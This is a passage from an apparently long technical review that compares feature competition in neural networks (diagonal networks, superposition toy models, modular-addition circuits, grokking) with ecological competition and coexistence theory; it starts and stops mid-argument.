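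The 2025 paper extends the analysis to overlapping features. Berthier proves that stopping early has nearly the same effect as weight decay. If all strengths start at ε, their average up to time t is close to what training would eventually reach with additional weight decay of log(1/ε)/t. The two match exactly under a condition that the worked example satisfies. Feature 2 survives a weight decay below 0.5, so it appears at time log(1/ε)/0.5, or about 37. In a test with four features and three training examples, 76% of 1,000 random problems met the condition. In Berthier's illustrations of problems that did not meet it, the match was within 4%.

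With general data, features can disappear as well as appear. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, let the two layers have separate weights, so that strengths can be negative, and assumed almost nothing about the data. They proved that a network with a tiny starting point jumps between states in which it makes the best use of some of the features and ignores the rest. In an example with two features, the network goes through four such states:

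| State | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first jump | 0.2 | 0 |
| After the second jump | 0 | 1.6 |
| End | −0.2 | 2 |

The invasion test explains the second jump. In this example r1 = 0.2, r2 = 0.16, M11 = 1, M12 = 0.2 and M22 = 0.1. Feature 1 grows faster at first, but its correlation with the answers is only about 40% of feature 2's. Feature 2 can invade at a rate of 0.12 once feature 1 is established, but feature 1 cannot invade an established feature 2 because its rate would be −0.12. Feature 2 therefore wins despite its slower initial growth, as Gause's *Schizosaccharomyces* should have done without air.

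In the last jump, feature 1 returns with the opposite sign and now corrects an error that feature 2 makes. This has no counterpart among species, since populations can't be negative. According to Pesme and Flammarion's formula for the jump times, feature 1 is absent for ten times as long as it was first present.

The same would happen to the excluded feature in the housing example. If strengths can be negative, the number of rooms returns with a strength of −0.16 and lowers the price estimate for houses with many rooms. This takes sixteen times as long as the floor area took to appear, and a weight decay above 0.0625 prevents it. So in a network of this kind, whether a feature that loses the competition stays out permanently may depend on weight decay or on stopping early.

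Features displace each other only when they overlap substantially. Pesme and Flammarion show that if the features are nearly perpendicular and their final strengths clearly differ, the network learns them one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and loses none.

### Why the starting point can matter

Priority effects require a niche overlap ρ above one, which can't happen in Berthier's network because ρ is the cosine of an angle. More generally, Champagnat, Jabin and Raoul (2010), in *Convergence to equilibrium in competitive Lotka-Volterra equations*, proved that every starting point with all species present leads to the same equilibrium if the competition coefficients are positive definite and symmetric, if necessary after rescaling. In regression, positive definite means that no feature is an exact combination of others on the training examples. Two diagonal networks trained on the same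 data should therefore end up with the same features, whatever their starting weights.

If larger networks learn different features after different random starts, the cause must be something this model leaves out or treats as a special case. One possibility is that the network has more features than training examples, so many combinations of strengths fit the data perfectly. For instance, if the only training example has the answer 2, and feature 1 has the value 2 on it while feature 2 has the value 1, then any strengths with 2θ1 + θ2 = 2 remove the error. Both ρ and the fitness ratio are exactly one, so neither feature can exclude the other, and the outcome depends on the starting strengths.

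| Starting strength of both features | Final strength of feature 1 | Final strength of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

As the starting strengths shrink, the network approaches the solution with the smallest total strength, which here uses only feature 1. Pesme and Flammarion describe the same tendency for diagonal networks in general. Weight decay also leaves only feature 1, because once feature 1 has settled, feature 2 shrinks at a rate of λ/2 and dies out whatever its starting strength.

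Extra layers are another possible cause. Pesme and Flammarion expect their result to hold for deeper diagonal networks, but they consider training without weight decay. With weight decay, a short calculation gives a different answer. If a feature passes through three layers with the same weight u in each, its strength is u³, and the weight changes at the speed

du/dt = 3u²(r − θ) − λu

where λ is now the pull itself. When u is small, u² is much smaller than u, and the pull is stronger than the learning. With r = 1 and λ = 0.1, a feature whose weight starts below about 0.033 fades away, while one that starts above this grows to a strength of about 0.97. An established competitor would reduce the error available to the newcomer and so raise the threshold, which is how a priority effect could arise. Rarity itself is a handicap here, as it was for Terry's solitary flies.

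A third cause is that most networks build their own features. The diagonal network is given its features, so r and M stay constant. In an ordinary network, the early layers change what the later layers receive, so the coefficients change too. This may be why Lotka–Volterra equations with fixed coefficients did not beat simpler baselines in any of the 60 fits to real training that Dipu and colleagues attempted.

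### Competition in a network with nonlinear neurons

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, found a similar kind of competition in a more realistic network, with two layers, nonlinear neurons, and weights that start at the usual size instead of close to zero. It is trained to learn a sum of functions, each of which depends on a single direction in the input. These target directions are perpendicular to one another, and the rest of the input is irrelevant. In the simulation that illustrates their theorem, the input has 100 dimensions, of which 20 matter, and the network has 250 neurons and is trained on 50,000 examples.

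Zhou and colleagues track "mass", their term for the average squared size of the weights in a group of directions or neurons. At first the total mass grows quickly, until the network's average output is right. After that the total can hardly change, so when mass grows in one place it shrinks elsewhere. It moves from the 80 irrelevant dimensions, which start with about four times as much, to the 20 relevant ones. Next, a few neurons that already point roughly along a target direction turn towards it, and small early advantages grow into large ones. Finally, mass moves from the other neurons to these aligned ones.

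The move into the relevant dimensions and the final move to the aligned neurons both approximately follow one pair of equations:

dp/dt = p(−λ + A(1 − p − Bq) + κ(1 − p))

dq/dt = q(−λ + A(1 − p − Bq))

Here p is the favoured mass, q is the competing mass and λ is weight decay. The A term is growth that both share, and it falls as the total approaches what the output requires. The κ term is an advantage that only p has, because p can reduce a part of the error that q cannot. Subtracting one growth rate from the other shows that the ratio q/p shrinks at the rate κ(1 − p) while p is below 1.

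Without weight decay, this advantage disappears as p approaches 1, because p removes the error that produced it. In the late stage, the equations reduce to a decline in q proportional to q², so q falls only as 1/t. With weight decay, p stops slightly short of 1, at 1 − λ/(A + κ). The small remaining error gives p a constant advantage of κλ/(A + κ), so q shrinks exponentially.

The difference is large. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the equations with A = 10, B = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, which gives a constant advantage of about 0.009. If q has fallen to 0.01, then by the late-stage approximation another 1,000 units of time reduce it to about 0.001 without weight decay, but to less than 0.000001 with it.

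Coexistence theory gives the same result. For these equations ρ is √(A/(A + κ)), or about 0.95. Without weight decay the fitness ratio is exactly 1/ρ, the boundary between coexistence and exclusion, and any weight decay moves it into exclusion. The diagonal network behaves the same way whenever one feature explains the answers completely, because r2 then equals c·r1 and the other feature's invasion growth rate is zero. If this carries over to larger networks, one trained without weight decay that fits its training data perfectly could retain redundant machinery for a very long time.

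Weight decay also keeps the winner from fitting the target exactly, so Zhou and colleagues switch it off in the last stage of their analysis, after the competing mass has almost gone.

The proof covers a slightly modified form of gradient flow, although ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in the simulation. It also requires perpendicular target directions and normally distributed inputs. A more important limit for the question of survival is that training eliminates only surplus weights, which are either in irrelevant directions or in neurons that only roughly do the work of the aligned ones. The 20 target directions do not exclude one another, and the network learns them all. The theorem therefore explains how training removes redundant weights, but it does not describe one useful feature displacing another.

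### Ecosystems that solve optimization problems

Ecologists found a similar link from the other side. Around 1970, Robert MacArthur showed that, in some models of competition for resources, the populations settle where a certain quadratic function is smallest. Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, write the model as

dN_i/dt = −N_i·∂Q/∂N_i

which has the same form as Berthier's equation before the derivative is worked out. With the remaining constants set to one, the function is

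Q = ½ Σ_α K_α(1 − Σ_j c_jα N_j)² + Σ_j m_j N_j

where K_α is the amount of resource α when nothing consumes it, c_jα is the rate at which species j finds that resource, and m_j is the cost of keeping an individual of species j alive. The first part is a squared error and the second is a penalty on total population.

Each resource thus corresponds to a training example, and a species' success at finding the resource corresponds to a feature's value on that example. Maintenance cost corresponds to weight decay. The match is imperfect because a resource drops out of the sum once consumers exhaust it, whereas a training example still pushes the network's output back toward the answer when the network overshoots.

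Marsland and colleagues illustrate the model with two species, two resources, and a maintenance cost of 1 for each species. The formula gives equilibrium populations of about 0.39 and 1.15. Raising both maintenance costs above about 1.53 eliminates the first species, although it could survive alone at any maintenance cost up to 3.25. Weight decay likewise applies equally to both competitors and removes the weaker one.

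A function like Q exists only if species affect each other symmetrically, though Marsland and colleagues allow for different ways of measuring the species' numbers. Conversely, *Convergence problems in nonlocal dynamics with nonlinearity* (2022) describes symmetric Lotka–Volterra systems as gradient flows under a special measure of distance, which a change of variables such as Berthier's θ = u²/4 can simplify. When competition is asymmetric, three species can displace one another in an endless cycle, like rock, paper and scissors. Gradient flow on a fixed loss can never return to a state it has left, because the loss always falls.

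*Constrained optimization as ecological dynamics with applications to random quadratic programming* (Mehta, Cui and colleagues, 2018) extends the link to quadratic programming, which means minimizing a quadratic function subject to a set of limits. Each quantity to be chosen corresponds to a resource, and each limit to a species. Suppose a number must be as close as possible to 10 without exceeding either of two limits, 6 and 5. Only the limit of 5 matters. In the matching ecosystem, two species eat one resource, which would stay at 10 if nothing ate it. One species needs a resource level of 6 to maintain its numbers, and the other needs 5. The second species eats the resource down to 5 and the first starves, so competitive exclusion of a species corresponds to a limit being redundant.

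*Machine Learning as Ecology* (Howell, Cui and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to support vector machines, an older type of classifier. These separate two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Only these nearest examples, called support vectors, determine where the boundary goes. Howell and colleagues treat each training example as a species and its influence on the boundary as its population size, so the support vectors are the species that survive. Examples from the same class compete, more strongly the more similar they are, and examples from opposite classes help each other.

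This translation led to a practical method for training on examples one at a time. When a new example arrives, the program calculates its invasion growth rate against the current support vectors. If the rate is negative, the program discards the example for good. Otherwise, it calculates the new equilibrium. The method distinguished handwritten fours from nines with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a standard support vector machine trained on all the data at once. Both kept about 750 of roughly 12,000 examples.

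Howell and colleagues trace the method's errors to the order in which examples arrive. The program discards an example that fails the invasion test, even though it might have passed after a later arrival changed the community. The order matters only because the program treats a negative growth rate as immediate and permanent extinction, whereas in the equations a species that has become very rare can still recover.

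## How do features share fewer dimensions than there are features?

In a diagonal network, each feature has its own weights, so features compete only for credit. In most networks they also compete for dimensions, because they share a layer that has fewer dimensions than there are features, and a feature can go unrepresented as a result. Elhage and colleagues built a small network that isolates the competition for dimensions.

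### A network that has to compress its input

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. At a sparsity of 0.95, each feature is present in one input out of 20. The network passes the list through a layer of only m dimensions and then tries to reproduce it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

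Column W_i of W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying by W adds up the directions of all the features present, and multiplying the result by Wᵀ gives a reading for each feature. The ReLU removes negative readings, and a slightly negative b lets it also remove small false readings above zero. This b makes the true readings too low, so the network lengthens the directions to compensate.

Training minimizes the average of

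Σ_i I_i(x_i − x′_i)²

over all inputs. The importance I_i determines how heavily an error in feature i counts. In a real network it would depend on what later layers do with the feature, but here the experimenters choose it.

When every feature is always present, a network with m dimensions represents only the m most important features, each in its own dimension. Without the ReLU, it does this however rarely features appear, but with the ReLU, it starts to represent more features as they become rarer. Elhage and colleagues saw this with 20 features in five dimensions, each feature 70% as important as the one before. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones last.

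To measure how much room a feature has, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j(Ŵ_i·W_j)²

where ‖W_i‖ is the length of the feature's direction and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length one. The sum includes feature i itself. For three directions 120° apart, it is 1 + ¼ + ¼, which gives the two thirds of a dimension mentioned earlier. Shi and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as the capacity defined in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, in different notation.

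With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, capacities clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular arrangement of directions.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

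Opposite pairs were the most common result across a wide range of sparsity levels. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this regularity was specific to their model.

### Two features and one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single dimension. Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the frequency of both from 1% to 100%. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The second feature was either not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

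One can calculate where a boundary should lie. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present, and suppose that the features occur independently. If feature 1 gets the dimension, the network reproduces it perfectly. The best it can do for feature 2 is to guess its average, p/2, every time. The cost is the importance of feature 2 times its variance:

I2(p/3 − p²/4)

If the features point in opposite directions instead, the layer stores x1 − x2. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the false reading of the other and both readings are exact. When both are present, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the cost is

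p²(I1 + I2)/6

Sharing gives a lower loss when p < 4·I2/(2·I1 + 5·I2). For importances I1 = 1 and I2 = 0.1, the threshold is 0.16. The table gives the losses in thousandths.

| Probability p | Feature 1 alone | Both share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.16 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.30 | 7.8 | 16.5 |

This compares only two of the possible solutions. The theoretical diagram by Elhage and colleagues adds a third, in which feature 2 gets the dimension. Shi and colleagues describe another, which Tom McGrath found through an exact calculation for the same network without b. In this solution, both features point the same way and the network confuses them. With equal importances, each reading is the average of the two values, and the total loss is p/3 − p²/4. Without b, leaving one feature out gives a loss of p/3, so confusing the features gives the lower loss.

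### Rare co-occurrence as a separate niche

The condition for sharing has a familiar form. If either feature could have the dimension to itself, sharing beats both alternatives exactly when

2p/(4 − 5p) < I1/I2 < (4 − 5p)/(2p)

This condition has the same form as Chesson's inequality, with I1/I2 as the fitness ratio. The term that replaces niche overlap depends only on how often the features occur, which determines how often they coincide. Features that seldom occur together can share a dimension, much as two animals can share a burrow by using it at different times of day. At p = 0.02, two features can share even if one is 97 times as important as the other. At p = 0.3, the limit is about four times, and above p = 4/7 they cannot share at any ratio.

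When features 1 and 2 are both rare and feature 1 is more valuable, whether feature 2 also gets room depends on their importances and on how often *feature 1* occurs. Let the importances be I1 and I2, and the frequencies p1 and p2. Leaving out feature 2 adds about I2·p2/3 to the loss, while letting the two share adds p1·p2(I1 + I2)/6. Making feature 2 rarer reduces both amounts by the same proportion, so p2 cancels when they are compared. Importance times frequency is therefore closer to the growth rate r, which measures how well a species does without competitors, than to fitness in Chesson's sense.

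In more crowded arrangements, a feature's own frequency does matter. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five equally important features in two dimensions, each present in 5% of inputs, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until below a certain frequency the network suddenly stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. This is probably because the rare feature's neighbours in a pentagon cause false readings of it whenever they occur, no matter how rare it is, while opposite pairs avoid these false readings.

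Comparing the solutions' total errors shows which is best, but not whether training reaches it. We can apply the invasion test here too, starting with feature 1 alone and adding feature 2 in the opposite direction with a small length ε. The error on feature 2 falls by about ε²·I2(p/3 − p²/4), because the network now partly recovers it. The error on feature 1 rises by about ε²·I1·p²/3, because feature 2 lowers feature 1's output whenever both are present. With importances of 1 and 0.1, the total error falls only if p is below about 0.1.

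Between 0.1 and 0.16, sharing is the better solution, but a weak feature 2 fades away. A network that starts with both features at full strength keeps them both, because gradient flow cannot increase the error, and representing feature 1 alone has a higher error. This priority effect arises without weight decay, unlike the one in the three-layer network. It follows from the loss function, though Elhage and colleagues did not derive it, and it fits their experience that gradient descent in very small networks often stopped at inferior arrangements. For their experiments in two dimensions, they fitted each network several times and kept the best result, so the published geometry shows what survives in the best run rather than a typical one.

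### When features share and when the winner takes all

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* explains such outcomes by treating capacity as a limited quantity that the network divides among features. The marginal value of capacity for a feature is how much the loss would fall if the feature had slightly more of it. At the best allocation, all partly represented features have the same marginal value, because otherwise moving a little capacity from a feature with a lower value to one with a higher value would reduce the loss. A feature with a full dimension can have a higher marginal value, because it cannot use any more capacity, and an ignored feature can have a lower one. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that the network can divide capacity in any proportion.

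The paper works this out for a network that has to compute Σ v_i·x_i², a weighted sum of squares, with too few neurons. The weight v_i measures the importance of feature i, and every feature has an average of zero and a variance of one. The best capacity for feature i is

C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3))·(v_i/λ) − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The number λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The kurtosis k is the average of x_i⁴, and it is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature that is usually absent and otherwise uniform around zero, k = 1.8/p. The table applies the formula to four features in two dimensions with k = 11, which corresponds to a frequency of about 16%.

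| Importance v | Capacity | Marginal value of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.13 |

The second and third features share a dimension. The fourth is also useful, but giving it a little capacity would help less than giving the same amount to the others.

Features share dimensions only when returns diminish, meaning that each additional fraction of a dimension is worth less than the one before. In this model, that happens only when k is above 3. Otherwise, each feature gets a full dimension or nothing. For the uniform features, the boundary is at p = 0.6, close to the 4/7 found above for two equally important features in a different network. When the researchers trained networks with several other activation functions, they saw the same general pattern, with abrupt changes for common features and gradual ones for rare features.

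Diminishing returns stabilize how features share dimensions, because a feature with little room gains more from a small addition than a feature with plenty. Increasing returns destabilize the sharing by favouring whichever feature already has more room.

### Which features compete with each other

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* also proves that when a network uses all its capacity, the features fall into groups that occupy dimensions at right angles to each other, so features interfere only within their own group. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) tested whether networks use all their capacity in 3,200 training runs of Elhage and colleagues' model, with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions. The features' capacities added up to approximately the number of dimensions across these runs.

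One example in *Spectral Superposition* has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line at right angles to it. Strengthening "rock" changes the readings of "paper" and "scissors" but not those of "heads" and "tails". If larger networks have the same structure, their features resemble many small communities more than one large community with random interactions, and the low odds of coexistence that Lechón-Alonso and colleagues calculated would not apply to them directly. The grouping was less exact when features were very rare, and the paper confirmed only in toy models that networks use all their capacity.

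Features in a group sometimes overlap for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* gives the example of the days of the week, which may share dimensions because their arrangement in a circle is useful information.

### Overlap is an outcome of training

In the diagonal network, the overlap between two features is their correlation in the training data, which training cannot change. The toy model instead learns how much two directions overlap.

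Elhage and colleagues showed that the directions a network uses for its features depend on which features occur together in the data. If features tend to occur together, the network puts them at right angles when it has enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, it puts them in nearby directions, so that each raises the reading of the other. With fewer still, it merges them into a single direction and loses the difference between them. If features never occur together, it puts them in opposite directions.

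Measured angles can therefore be a misleading guide to how strongly features compete. Two features that point in opposite directions overlap as much as possible, yet they may share a dimension with almost no increase in the network's loss. Features at right angles don't interfere, but they may be the pair that would compete hardest if the network had to put them in one dimension. Calculating niche overlap from the angles would give the wrong answer in both cases. How often features occur together is a better counterpart to niche overlap, because the data determine it before training begins.

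Feature directions also move in sudden steps during training. In one run where all features ended up in opposite pairs, the capacities of some features jumped between values and changed places, and the loss dropped each time. In another experiment, six features shared three dimensions and were split into two sets whose members always occurred together. The network went through several distinct arrangements before it settled on an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set, though not every run took the same route.

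This freedom to rearrange is a serious objection to forecasting survival with a fixed table of competition coefficients. A feature that seems about to lose its place may rotate into a direction where it interferes less with other features. But it can't rotate if there is only one dimension, and a feature that starts too weak may fade before it reaches a better direction. Random starting weights can also cause sharing that the network doesn't need. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which these weights brought several features together on the same neuron, although each could have had its own, and regularization or noise kept them there.

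The same reasoning leads to a prediction about continued training that none of these studies tested. Two features can share a dimension with little loss as long as they are rarely active together. If they occur together more often in new training data, the loss from sharing rises. In the earlier example, with importances of 1 and 0.1, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping feature 2 when p is 0.1, but twice the loss when p is 0.3. Unless there is room for it elsewhere in the network, the less important feature is then at risk of being dropped, even though it has become more common and is no less useful.

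### Counting features in trained networks

Outside toy models, researchers do not know in advance which features a network has, and have to estimate them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used one to count features. They calculated each direction's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs, and then the effective number of features:

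F = e^H, where H = −Σ_i p_i·log p_i

If four directions have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a community. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above one means that features have to share dimensions. In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

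Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test a theory about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail. In this theory, an attacker could exploit interference by slightly activating many features that all disturb the same reading. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in the toy model. Training on such attacks should therefore reduce superposition. It did in the toy model, but superposition disappeared only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input.

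In image classifiers, adversarial training increased the effective number of features when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, but reduced it when the task was hard or the network was small. Bereska and colleagues call these regimes abundance and scarcity, and found them in three types of network and on three image datasets. This suggests that whether a new demand adds or removes features depends on how much spare capacity the network has. However, the count depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the real features, and because it is only a total, it cannot show which features disappeared.

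### Do language models drop features or crowd them?

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines what happens to the features that do not fit as a network gets wider. Liu, Liu and Gore modified the toy model so that some features were much more common than others, and used weight decay to control superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the most common ones, and the rest had directions of almost zero length. When they replaced weight decay with a pull towards length one, the network represented nearly all 1,000 features in as few as ten dimensions. The loss of features under ordinary weight decay agrees with the diagonal network, where weight decay removed the weaker of two competitors.

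When a network drops features, its loss is proportional to their combined frequency, so adding dimensions helps more when the next features it can represent are common. When it keeps every feature, the loss comes from interference between them. The average squared overlap between many directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss unless the feature frequencies are very unequal. The most common features still have longer directions that are nearly at right angles, while rarer ones overlap more.

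Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a feature and examined the final layer, which has one direction for each feature. All the models had strong superposition. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent, close to the prediction.

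Language models appear to crowd their words together instead of dropping the rare ones. This is surprising, because developers usually train them with weight decay. Liu and colleagues suggest that the standard loss for predicting words may be responsible, since the model needs a direction for each word to lower its probability where it doesn't fit. The evidence is limited to the final layer. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not show that interference causes the loss to fall this way throughout the network, and word fragments are much simpler than the features behind behaviours such as refusal.

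### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only has to store its input and read it back, whereas a real network computes new features from old ones. It might, for example, combine "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog" into a feature for French text about dogs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a design for a single layer that computes such combinations for many pairs of features, using far fewer neurons than there are combinations.

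Computing features nevertheless takes many more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved this with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose that, with the right weights, a network can compute any chosen list of M pairwise combinations. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes about M·log M bits. A network with a few layers of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, M can be at most about n²/log n. With 1,000 neurons, that is on the order of 100,000 computed features. The number of features the same neurons could store grows exponentially with n.

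Shi and colleagues caution that the limit applies to a network design that must handle every possible list. One particular list may need far fewer neurons, so the limit does not measure how close a trained network is to capacity.

A design on paper doesn't show what training will produce. Shi and colleagues recount experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network handled half of the features and dropped the other half when trained on squared error, but handled all 100 about equally well when the loss used a higher power of the error. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

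A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a network can either drop 50 of 100 features, with an error of 1 on each, or share its neurons among all 100, with an error of s on each. With squared error, sharing is better if 100s² is less than 50, so s must be below 0.71. With the fourth power, s only has to be below 0.84. A higher power penalizes complete failure on a few features more heavily relative to small errors on all of them, so the loss falls more when a neglected feature first gets a little room. The number of neurons, the features and their frequencies were the same in both cases, so the choice of loss alone determined whether half of the features were lost.

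## Which features survive in small trained networks?

In the toy models above, the experimenters gave the network its features, but a network that learns arithmetic has to build its own. For one kind of arithmetic, researchers know in advance which features the network could build, so Ding and colleagues were able to track a full set of competing features throughout training.

### Circles that compete to add numbers

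The networks learned addition modulo 59, where 40 + 30 = 11. For each number from 0 to 58, a network stores an embedding, a list of 128 values that training adjusts. It passes the embeddings of the two inputs through two layers of 100 neurons and outputs an answer. Training ran for 30,000 steps on 80% of all input pairs, with strong weight decay.

One way to add such numbers is to place them around a circle and add angles. The circle of frequency k puts the number t at the point

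(cos(2πkt/59), sin(2πkt/59))

Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the frequency 1 circle and two places apart on the frequency 2 circle. There are 29 different circles, and a random embedding contains a faint trace of every one. Ding and colleagues tracked each circle's signal, meaning its squared size within the embedding. Most signals shrank to almost nothing, and three to five circles survived.

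One experiment tested which circles survive by training 50 times from each of ten starting embeddings, changing the other weights and the choice of training examples. The stronger a circle's initial signal, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. A circle survived nearly every time when its initial signal was raised well above the others, and rarely when it was lowered well below them.

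Early growth mattered too. A linear classifier that used each circle's initial signal and its rate of change at the fourth step separated survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy. But if the sample contained all 29 circles in their natural proportions, predicting that no circle survives would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The experiments that changed the signal directly are better evidence.

Ding and colleagues call initial signal and early growth measures of fitness, though an ecologist would call initial signal a head start. Because 59 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable factor turns any circle into any other without changing which sums are correct, so all 29 circles are equally good at the task, apart from chance differences due to the choice of training examples. According to coexistence theory, starting abundances can decide which of several equal competitors survive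 only if niche overlap is at least one, as in a priority effect. The result rules out the simplest case of the diagonal network, in which every starting point leads to the same survivors.

### Why one circle is not enough

A single circle contains enough information to solve the task, but every network ended up with more than one. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it failed. With two circles its error was still large, and with three it was close to zero.

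A rough calculation suggests why several circles can coexist. Suppose each circle adds cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59) to the score of a candidate answer c. With one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.994. With circles of frequency 1, 8 and 21, the right answer scores 3 and the closest wrong one about 2.1, because answers that are close together on one circle are far apart on another. Once one circle is strong, adding a second therefore reduces the error more than strengthening the first. Each circle limits its own growth more than it limits the growth of the others, which is the condition for coexistence.

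In another set of experiments, Ding and colleagues erased most circles from the embedding before training began.

| Circles in the starting embedding | Circles after training |
|---|---|
| All 29 | Usually 3 to 5 |
| The one that finished strongest in an earlier run | 4, including some that started at zero |
| The two that finished strongest in an earlier run | The same 2, with very low error |
| One or two at random | At least 3 |

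The two strong circles kept all others out, as the invasion test would predict if they left little error to remove. The revivals are harder to fit into the theory, because a population of zero stays at zero in the Lotka–Volterra equations, but here circles with no signal came back when the existing ones performed poorly.

The effects of embedding width and weight decay agree better with the earlier sections. On average, more circles survived as the embedding widened from 16 to 128 dimensions. Without weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed on sums outside its training data. The number of surviving frequencies gradually fell as weight decay increased.

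Ding and colleagues also fitted equations to the signals over the first 1,000 steps, after which weight decay dominates. An equation with products of signals, which they based on Lotka–Volterra, matched the data closely but overfitted, and its errors piled up when they used it to recompute the whole run. A linear equation tracked the run well:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij x_j + b_i

This is weaker evidence against the ecological equations than it seems, because the comparison did not include their actual form. The version that failed had the product of every pair of signals in each circle's equation, even pairs that did not involve that circle. With 29 circles, that makes 464 coefficients per circle, while the ecological form needs only 30, as many as the linear equation. The linear equation does have the advantage that its constant b_i allows a circle to grow from nothing. But it describes a completed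 run, and nobody used it to forecast which circles would survive in a new one.

### Memorizing and general solutions

Whole solutions to a task can compete as well. In grokking, a network gets every training example right long before it gets new examples right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to competition between two circuits, which are mechanisms inside the network that produce its answers. A memorizing circuit stores the answer to each training example, and a general circuit calculates it.

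The memorizing circuit and the general circuit both fit the training data, but they differ in efficiency, meaning how confident an answer a circuit gives for a certain total size of its weights. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. The network learns the memorizing circuit faster, but that circuit needs larger weights with each additional training example, while the general circuit needs the same size of weights however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit becomes the more efficient one.

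Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, using small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained some networks on random answers, which follow no rule, so that these networks could only memorize. As they expected, networks that memorized larger datasets needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the general solution did not.

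Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict what happens when a trained network continues training on less data. They trained a network on all possible sums until it made no errors, then continued training it on a small subset of them. Although nothing in the subset contradicted the general solution, the network lost that solution whenever the subset was too small, and its accuracy on the remaining sums fell to almost zero. This happened below a sharp threshold in subset size, which, as predicted, did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They named the effect ungrokking and also found it in other tasks.

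A theory of survival should predict which competitor a change in conditions will eliminate, and of the experiments in this section, ungrokking comes closest to showing this. The result also makes sense in ecological terms, although Varma and colleagues did not use them. The two circuits do the same job on the training data, so their niche overlap is about one, and any difference in efficiency should decide which survives. Any amount of weight decay is enough for the more efficient circuit to eliminate the other. The theory did not predict the dataset size at which the outcome would change.

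At the critical dataset size, the circuits could in principle coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of that size, and found at least six that ended with middling accuracy on new sums. Many others stayed at that level for millions of passes through the data before reaching perfect accuracy. The researchers guessed that most of the six would have done the same with more time, so in some of these networks one circuit may have been slowly displacing the other.

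Whether coexistence is possible depends on how cost grows with output. In a simulation by Varma and colleagues, the size of the weights behind a circuit grows as the κ-th root of its output, as it does in a network with κ layers. If the two circuits share no weights, outputs w_G and w_M cost

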